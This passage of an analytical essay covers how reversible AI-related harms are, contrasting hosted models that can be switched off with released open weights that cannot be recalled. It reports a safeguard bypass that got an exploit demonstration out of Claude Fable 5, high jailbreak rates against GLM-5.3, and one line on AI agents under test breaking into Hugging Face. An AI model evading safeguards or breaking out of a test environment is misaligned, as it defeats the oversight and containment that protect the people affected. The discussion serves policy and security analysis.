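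The minister responsible rejects this account in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded. She also refuses to reassess the files because that would delay the work and alarm families who had been promised certainty. The number of mistaken payments will therefore probably remain unknown. Paying doubtful claims was arguably the lesser evil after the state had disbelieved honest parents for years, but the state would not have faced this choice if it had investigated promptly.

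### Losses that remain after the system stops

If an AI system contributes to a death, the harm cannot be repaired. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If a court finds that a chatbot contributed to a death, the provider can change the model for other users and pay damages to the family. Both are worth doing, but neither reverses the harm the way a refund reverses a financial loss.

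Sometimes people cannot agree on what to withdraw. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

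Everyone knew about the deaths at once, but the detection lag had not ended because nobody had established their cause. Switching off the AI would not fix the problem if the cause was outdated intelligence, and updating the maps would not be enough if officers had trusted the software too readily. Other schools remain at risk until the cause is known.

Sexual deepfakes are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people. The company behind an image generator can disable it within hours, but the pictures are already on other people's devices. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This limits how far an image spreads, but victims usually have to find the image before they can report it. The law also doesn't reach private devices, so victims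 can never be sure that every copy is gone.

Whether people can recover from a leak of personal data depends on what leaked. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the fault. The loss of a card number is largely repairable because a bank can issue a new card. The exposure of a medical history can't be repaired this way, because the history can't be replaced and an employer who has learned of a diagnosis will still know about it.

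### Harms that are slow to appear

AI may also be reducing the number of entry-level jobs or causing students to learn less. People could recover from much of this if the cause became clear early enough, but the evidence is slow to arrive and hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

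Both findings may be correct, since the countries and methods differ. But a government that wanted to act on them would not know how much of the fall AI caused, and it would have no single system to withdraw, because thousands of employers make their own hiring decisions. A 23-year-old who waits two years for a first job can still have a good career. If the uncertainty lasts ten years, many people will have missed the usual way into their profession, and firms may have fewer experienced workers to train newcomers.

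Schools are in a better position to measure AI's effects, though few studies have done so. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

The number of useful studies depends partly on how schools introduce the software. If a district gives it to half its schools a year before the rest, it can compare exam results and offer extra teaching to pupils who have fallen behind. A district that introduces it everywhere at once has no comparison group, and may blame a fall in results on the new textbooks or on the pupils.

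The table puts the four questions to each case.

| Case | Did anyone notice in time? | Could anyone withdraw the cause? | Could anyone repair the damage? | Did later choices remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Within three days, after tests missed it | Yes, in about five days | No known remedy for users who acted on bad advice | Yes, OpenAI had the previous version |
| Waymo on freeways | Yes, before any reported injury | Yes, twice | No reported injuries to repair | Yes, the cars stayed on ordinary streets |
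| Robodebt | Critics did within two years, but the government continued for three more | Yes, in 2019 | Most of the money, but not the deaths | For the state, but not for those who died |
| Dutch benefits scandal | No, it took about 14 years | Yes | In part, and still under way | For the state, but families lost years together |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Often only after the death | Yes, if the model is hosted | No | Not for the person who died |
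| Minab school strike | The deaths at once, the cause not yet | Not until someone establishes the cause | No | Not for the children |
| Sexual deepfakes | Often only when the victim finds them | The generator, but not the copies | In part | The victim may have to live with the images for good |
| Leaked personal data | Sometimes | The leak, but not the copies | Only if the data can be replaced | Depends on the data |
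| Fewer entry-level jobs | Not yet clear | No single system to withdraw | Largely, if help comes early | Fewer with each year of delay |
| Weaker learning | Only with a comparison group | Yes, school by school | Largely, if help comes early | Fewer as pupils get older |

### When a society learns but the victims do not recover

In most of these cases the public can still change course, even when nothing can help the victims. One argument for accepting some irreversible losses is therefore that everyone who later uses the corrected technology is safer, and that the older way of doing things has victims too.

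Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study that counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, warns that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older results may not apply to the cars now on the road. But if the figures are even roughly right, banning the cars would leave more people injured, some of them permanently.

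This argument cannot justify most of what happened under Robodebt. The government had enough evidence to abandon the scheme by 2017, and no one learned anything new from the suffering of the people it pursued over the next two years.

The argument is also weaker when the people at risk have not agreed to take part. Someone who orders a robotaxi has accepted some risk, but a pedestrian has not. Benefit claimants have even less choice, because they cannot take their claims to another government. OpenAI did not announce its April update in advance, so ChatGPT's users did not know that they would be the ones to discover its faults. The company later said it planned to let volunteers try some versions first.

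Organisers of driverless car trials cannot get consent from everyone on a public road. They owe people who cannot refuse at least good evidence that the trial makes them safer. Waymo's claim of 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians therefore matters more here than its record with passengers.

Compensation answers part of the objection. Economists sometimes count a policy as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do, but this doesn't help losers who aren't paid. Even when compensation is paid, it covers only some of the loss. Under the terms set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), Robodebt victims could claim up to A$50,000 for a physical or psychiatric injury. If the debt had contributed to a death, the estate could claim reasonable funeral costs, but close relatives could claim for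 their own suffering only if they had developed a recognised psychiatric illness. In the Netherlands, the government set payments of €2,000 to €10,000 for each affected child, according to NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021), but these amounts can't make up for a childhood spent in care.

The losses also fall unequally. The Dutch tax office admitted subjecting 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2020). Robodebt, by design, affected only people who had claimed benefits. The judge who approved the latest settlement described government officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

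This is unfair, and it also slows learning, because people in power hear least from those who bear the losses. California's regulators acted six days after three driverless cars entered a construction zone, while Australia's government took about three years to act on complaints from people on benefits.

Even when each loss can be repaired, there may be too many to repair them all. The average Robodebt demand was about A$4,000, which any government could refund. But software can easily send out hundreds of thousands of wrong demands, and people then have to examine the resulting claims one by one. By June 2026, more than 20,000 Dutch parents had asked for compensation beyond the standard amount. Without intervention, some would have died before the original procedure reached their claims, since by the minister's estimate it would have taken at least another ten to twenty years.

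A society can still learn from irreversible losses, but correcting a policy does not compensate its victims. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, which may make future claimants safer if governments follow them. Nothing in those recommendations can make up for what happened to the mothers who lost their sons.

### Conditions for a sound local experiment

A local trial of an AI system, or of a rule about one, is still a reasonable way to learn if the trial is contained and people can notice, stop and compensate for any harm it causes.

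A contained trial exposes a limited number of people, and its effects stay among them. Waymo's freeway service was limited to certain areas, and a car that drives into a construction zone in Phoenix endangers only people nearby. A tool that makes sexual deepfakes cannot be contained by limiting how many people use it, because the images can be shared with anyone. Technical barriers meant to contain a trial may also fail, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

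To notice harms, a trial's organisers have to decide in advance what to look for and compare the people in the trial with similar people outside it. The trial must also last long enough for the harms to appear, which is difficult with effects on careers. People who believe the system has harmed them need to be able to complain to someone with the power to pause it. Many people complained about Robodebt, but their complaints did not reach anyone willing to use that power.

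A trial can be stopped if someone has clear authority to end it and the old way of working is still available. OpenAI could return to an earlier model, but an office whose staff have lost the skill to work without the software may be unable to go back. Restarting a trial should require evidence. California will not let Waymo back on its freeways until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The changes made after May did not work, so regulators have good reason to require evidence instead of accepting another promise.

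The organisers should also prepare to compensate people by setting money aside and keeping complete records from the first day, so that nobody has to guess years later who received which letter. They should keep the trial small enough for their complaints office to handle. If the office can settle 500 claims a year, a trial that might wrong 5,000 people is too large, even if each claim is small.

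Taken literally, this last condition would forbid any trial in which someone might die, including trials of driverless cars and many new medicines. That would be too strict, because people also die when useful inventions arrive late. A better rule would require strong evidence beforehand that the people exposed to a trial, including those who never agreed to take part, will be safer than they would be otherwise. The organisers should also commit to stopping if the results suggest that those people are less safe.

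The city that wants to screen applications for rent support could meet all these conditions quite easily. For the first three months, it could run the model in one district and leave every decision to its caseworkers, who would not see the model's answers until they had decided. The city could then examine each case where the model and the caseworker disagreed. If the model rejected eligible families, no family would have lost its home because of it, and the city would still have caseworkers to make the decisions.

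## Why released weights cannot be called back, while hosted models can

The city in that example could end its trial in an afternoon, and companies can withdraw far larger hosted systems almost as quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest Claude models for every customer on the day a government order arrived, and restored them 19 days later. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, and neither the company nor any government can now withdraw them.

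### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit it.

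When the US government learned of this, it used export controls, which restrict the goods and technologies people may send or show to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its status page listed the suspension about three and a half hours after the order arrived. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than the chips that train it.

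Customers could still use Anthropic's other models. That weekend, software developers were advised to send difficult work to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and to switch back to Fable only after checking that it responded. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommended that businesses consider whether they needed a way to check the nationality of the people using their AI tools.

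The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of borders because any business could run it on its own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model long before, so the order can't have caused the release, but it did make the advertising more persuasive. A government that shuts off hosted models too readily may push customers towards open-weight models, which it can't shut off.

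During the shutdown, Anthropic repaired the fault by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also made Fable refuse more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let Mythos return to a limited group. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

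Anthropic's tests give some reason to doubt that the order was justified. It tested eight other models, and all eight could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi family. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the government switched off the one model in the group that had just been given unusually strong safeguards and left the others running. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the quick reversal showed how hard it was to maintain such a restriction while similar abilities remained available elsewhere.

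Even so, both the release and the shutdown could be reversed. The shutdown ended access to a possibly dangerous model within hours, and if it was unnecessary, customers lost the product for less than three weeks. The power to withdraw a model can also be misused. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration. The shutdown also could not undo anything done with Fable in its first three days, so anyone who had used it to find vulnerabilities still had the list.

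### How Kimi K3 spread

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and put the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, on 27 July. The 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The files are too large for an ordinary laptop but fit on a single large hard drive. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

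Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices. The Chinese commentator 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, lists six foreign businesses and software projects that had prepared their systems in advance so that customers could use the model on the day of its release. Hugging Face's chief executive said no earlier release on the site had gained attention so fast. If Moonshot had discovered a serious danger that evening, it would have needed the cooperation of all these companies, and of everyone else who had finished a download, to withdraw the model.

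Moonshot AI has no legal right to recall the files of its model *Kimi-K3*, because the licence contains no clause allowing it. The licence lets anyone copy, modify, pass on and sell the model free of charge, though companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3".

One way copies then multiply is through mirroring, in which other users repost the model under their own names. For example, DD54's *Kimi K3* reproduces Moonshot's page under a separate account, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists the weight files in an individual user's storage. If Moonshot deleted the original, people could still download the model from a mirror.

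People also modify the model. Some retrain it for their own purposes, and others compress it by storing each weight with less precision, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offers a 594-gigabyte version, 62% smaller than the original. AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* provides a range of compressed versions, partly as an archive for when cheaper machines can run them. Modified copies are harder to find than exact ones. A website can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.

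Private copies are the hardest to recall because nobody can count them. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, an earlier model, displays 5.35 million downloads. This differs from the number of existing copies because an automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, most people who download a model eventually delete it, and the figure excludes copies shared on hard drives. Nobody could therefore prove that a recall was complete. Even if every known copy were deleted, one person with a private copy could put the model back online.

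In November Moonshot also released the weights of a successor, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but that did not remove any copies of K3.

The table compares what the two developers can do about a problem they discover after launch.

| Power | Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | Kimi K3 (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days and searches it for misuse | Moonshot can watch only its own service |
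| Update safeguards | Anthropic added a new classifier for every user | Moonshot can publish a new version, which people may ignore |
| Ban a user | Anthropic can close the account | Moonshot can close an account, but the user can go to another host or run a copy |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic did so within hours | Moonshot can close its own page and service, but other copies remain |

People who hold a model's weights can also remove the refusals that its developer trained into it.

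The powers in the middle column still exist after a model becomes public, because most people who use a model as large as K3 do so through a host. Each of the seven companies on OpenRouter can monitor its own customers and close their accounts. But a banned customer can move to another company, which may have looser rules, and no single host can withdraw the model. Hosts have no control over a user who buys the machines to run K3 privately.

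### Two earlier attempts at recall

Meta tried and failed to take back the weights of its language model LLaMA in 2023. That February, it offered the model to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to switch off. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for fetching them. Some pages disappeared, but the model kept circulating, and hobbyists soon had compressed versions running on laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

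Microsoft acted faster than Meta but also failed to recall its model. In April 2024 a team of its researchers published WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to run the toxicity test that the company's release process required. Other people had already downloaded the weights and put them back online. Meta's licence had prohibited what the leaker did, whereas Microsoft had published its model under a standard open-source licence that allowed anyone to redistribute it.

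As far as is known, neither model caused a disaster, and the WizardLM-2 test might well have found nothing alarming. But conditions for a recall will rarely be better than they were for Microsoft, which noticed its mistake almost at once, knew exactly what to withdraw and wanted to withdraw it.

### Release, leak, theft and imitation

Developers can lose control of a model without deciding to publish it, and the chances of recovery depend on how they lost it.

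*Deliberate release* is the most common route and the easiest to observe. K3 and its successor are two of many examples from 2026. Unlike the other routes, a deliberate release has a last moment when someone can still stop it, because the developer chooses the date.

In a *leak*, someone with legitimate access passes the weights on or publishes them by mistake. LLaMA leaked this way, as did a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer posted a compressed copy online. The best-known leak of 2026 involved software but no weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, and copies spread before the company could have them removed. Weights leaked to the public are as hard to recall as weights the developer released on purpose.

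Theft is different because a thief usually wants to keep the model to himself. A spy agency, for example, gains nothing by giving a stolen model to its rivals. There may therefore be only a few copies, which the police could in principle seize, but they could not prove that they had found them all. Switching off the original would cut off legitimate customers without stopping the thief. The victim may not even know about the theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had begun uploading files in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023.

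Ding took documents rather than model weights, and no leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a flagship model. Because successful thieves keep quiet, the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring.

The research organisation RAND examined how developers could prevent such thefts in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It described 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to breaking into a supplier's software, and proposed five levels of security:

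- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers who attack many targets and spend little effort on each.
- Level 3 should stop organised criminal groups and most disloyal employees.
- Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 should stop those states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies and years of work. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but said it did not expect to stop determined states.

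Anthropic introduced several measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, a thief would need about two weeks to copy a large model's 1.56 terabytes of weights, which gives security staff time to notice. Once the same files are public, downloading them takes an afternoon.

In *imitation*, the weights stay with the developer. Another company asks the hosted model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 3.4 million of these exchanges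 to Moonshot.

K3 has attracted the same suspicion. It nearly matched the leading Western models on popular tests but did much worse at hacking and mathematics, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. The gap is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can be poor at mathematics for many other reasons. The accusation about the accounts is more specific, but it comes from a competitor and concerns a period months before K3 appeared.

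If this is true, imitation limits how fully a developer can withdraw any hosted model. Anthropic can close the fraudulent accounts, but whoever collected the answers keeps them. If an imitator then publishes a model trained on them, some of the original's abilities become permanently available. The copy is usually worse than the original and lacks the host's safeguards. Hosting still gives a developer far more control than publication does, but that control weakens as people save more of the model's answers.

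### What law can still reach

The United States has mostly tried to control weights before they are published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-weight development outside the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

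The exemption has some logic, since a licence to export a file that anyone abroad can already download would achieve nothing. An article in Just Security argues that attempts to keep open models from particular countries would be porous, and that governments should instead assess each model's risk and use that to decide how its developer may release it. The decision would then come before release, when it can still prevent copying. If the assessor underestimates the danger, the release cannot be undone.

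Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and largely gave up. An inspector can find a missile part at the border, and the seller no longer has it once it ships, but a file can be sent across many borders at once while the sender keeps a copy.

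Running a large model takes more physical infrastructure than copying its weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. There are four plausible chokepoints.

**Websites that distribute weights** are the easiest targets for a government trying to recall a model. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order to remove K3, after which people who were only curious might give up. But K3's page also links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese website, and after the LLaMA leak people shared the weights over BitTorrent, which doesn't need a website to host the files.

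**Cloud providers** rent out computers, so people can run K3 without buying the hardware. A government could require providers to identify their customers and refuse certain uses. The United States proposed reporting rules for cloud companies with foreign customers, but the rules never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind them. Such rules would also be limited because a provider can usually see how many chips a customer rents, but not which model is running on them unless it inspects the customer's data.

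Business users have offices, bank accounts and other assets that legal penalties could reach. After K3's release, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to another Lawfare article. It was also considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. The Treasury Secretary said sanctions were "on the table". *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open* (Feng, 2026) links the debate to the growing use of Chinese open models abroad. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions.

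Liability would probably lead the large American hosting services to drop K3, because they could offer other models instead. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might slow work on its next model by making supplies harder to get, but it would have no effect on the files already published.

Chips are scarce and expensive, and only a few companies make the best ones. 张 puts the minimum cost of equipment to run K3 at 2 million yuan, a little under $300,000. Export controls can raise that price or limit how many machines a buyer abroad can get. But they do little about chips buyers already own, and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei announced on the day of the release that its Ascend chips could run the model.

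These measures can make K3 more expensive and less convenient to use, but no government could eliminate every copy. Generating a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, costs about $15 at the prices on OpenRouter. If every host and cloud provider refused to run K3, someone who wanted the same text would first have to spend nearly $300,000 on equipment. The actual difference in cost would be smaller, because some foreign hosts would ignore the ban and compressed versions need less hardware, but it would still deter many people.

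How much it helps to make released weights more expensive to misuse depends on how the harm happens. A gang that runs romance scams needs to message thousands of people every day, and it stops when the messages cost more than the victims pay. Higher costs would shrink that business even if the gang kept its copy of the weights. Law enforcement works this way against counterfeit goods and spam, which it has never eliminated.

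Some harms require very little use of the model. If a model could give someone the missing step in making a dangerous pathogen, one private copy and a few days of computing might be enough, and a state or a wealthy group could easily afford the hardware. Controls on hosts and chips would stop the poorest attackers and delay some others, but they would not affect someone who already had the files and the hardware when the rules came into force.

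## Whether the danger from released weights lasts

Anyone with a private copy of a model's weights can keep it indefinitely, because nobody can withdraw a copy they cannot find. But the harm the owner can do with it changes over time. Companies may fix most of the vulnerabilities that the model can exploit this year, or the owner may train it to exploit new ones. The danger lasts only as long as the model can do harm despite other people's efforts to protect themselves.

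### What makes the danger shrink or grow

Suppose a released model can exploit a flaw in the booking software of 1,000 clinics. The software's maker issues a patch that removes the flaw, and 950 clinics install it within a month. The model is as capable as before, but it can now exploit the flaw at only 50 clinics. Better defences, such as stricter limits on who can reach the booking system from outside, may protect some of those 50 even if they never install the patch.

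AI is already speeding up this work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of the model in April 2026. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations made public in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders now have a chance to win outright, whereas for years software makers could only hope to make attacks too expensive for most attackers.

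Models also become obsolete. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a developer who regrets a release can stop offering downloads and publish a safer replacement. Ordinary users will probably switch because they want the better product. A criminal has no reason to give up the more dangerous version until something even more useful to them appears, so the old model's obsolescence makes nobody safer.

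Further training can make a model more dangerous after its weights are released. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Both have the same base model of 700 billion weights, and Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to additional training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. Few outsiders have the staff and computers to train on this scale, but anyone with the weights can attempt a smaller version. A test on the day of release therefore doesn't measure the most a model will ever be able to do.

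Better tools have a similar effect. Mozilla's engineers found many more flaws in Firefox within a few months, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes both to improved models and to the engineers' better methods of directing them, combining them and discarding false alarms. An attacker can apply better methods to a model downloaded a year earlier.

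Computing also gets cheaper, so more people can afford to run a given model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. Those were new, smaller models rather than old ones that had become cheaper to run, but both trends reduce the amount of money an attacker needs.

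### Patching software and protecting people

A patch works well because every copy of a program has the same flaw, so the maker can write one fix and send it to millions of machines, often within days. Any machine that installs it is safe from that attack. Defenders can also find and fix flaws before anyone attacks, which leaves fewer for attackers to use.

Biology has no equivalent. If a released model helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, researchers would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade people to take it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an exceptional effort took almost eleven months to get from the virus's published genetic sequence to Britain's first authorisation of a vaccine, and people in many poor countries waited another year or more for a dose. Searching for weaknesses in advance also helps less. A scientist who discovers how a virus could evade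 human immunity can't remove that weakness from eight billion people, and publishing the discovery may help an attacker.

Measures that work against many pathogens would reduce the danger from models already in circulation, but they take years to build. These include better ventilation, stocks of masks, testing sewage for early signs of an outbreak, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. Attackers also need materials and laboratory skill, which limits how many people could act on a model's advice. But knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays useful after a company updates its software, so a model released with that knowledge in 2026 could still help an attacker in 2036.

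The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This doesn't show that the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open-weight models always lag behind closed ones, defenders get some warning of what attackers will soon have. Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their release dates.

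In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight required at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model from five months earlier.

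AISI got the higher figure from simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it plans badly over a long task, even if it could manage the next step.

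The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes joint tests from the same month, in which K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models did so in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the code behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

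The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They could not conclude more because the simulated network had no staff or software defending it, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The ranking therefore understates how much of K3's hacking ability the public could use, compared with that of the American models.

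In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag was longer than the one for AI in general, which Epoch AI estimated had averaged four months since January 2026. Results vary considerably between tests. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one measure of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result for an open model.

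All these figures describe how long open models took to catch up in the past. AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

### How defenders use the lag, and how they lose it

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only hosted models can find a certain kind of flaw, their providers can give defenders access first and watch for attackers using them. Neither measure is possible once an open model can find the same flaws.

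Defenders have less time than the full lag. Suppose the provider spends one month choosing trusted partners, the partners spend two months searching for flaws, and software makers take another month to write and test the fixes. Everyone else then has two months to install them if the lag is six months, and no time if it is four.

Fasano and colleagues argue that the head start from Project Glasswing ended with GLM-5.3, less than five months after it began. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people distrust open ones. But CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. By Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 probably fell short of Mythos Preview, so defenders may have had a little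 longer than Anthropic suggests.

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox's code is public, and a fix can appear there before Mozilla has sent it to any users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap. They gave the model only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out, and it produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

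Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing their set-up. An amateur could not easily afford that, but a criminal group might pay it once and reuse the result. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same total spending. Mozilla has since fixed a further flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, so future attempts should be harder.

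Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week. A hospital that has to test each update before installing it on medical equipment can't move that fast, so a patch that protects most people may temporarily leave the hospital in more danger.

### The case for open weights

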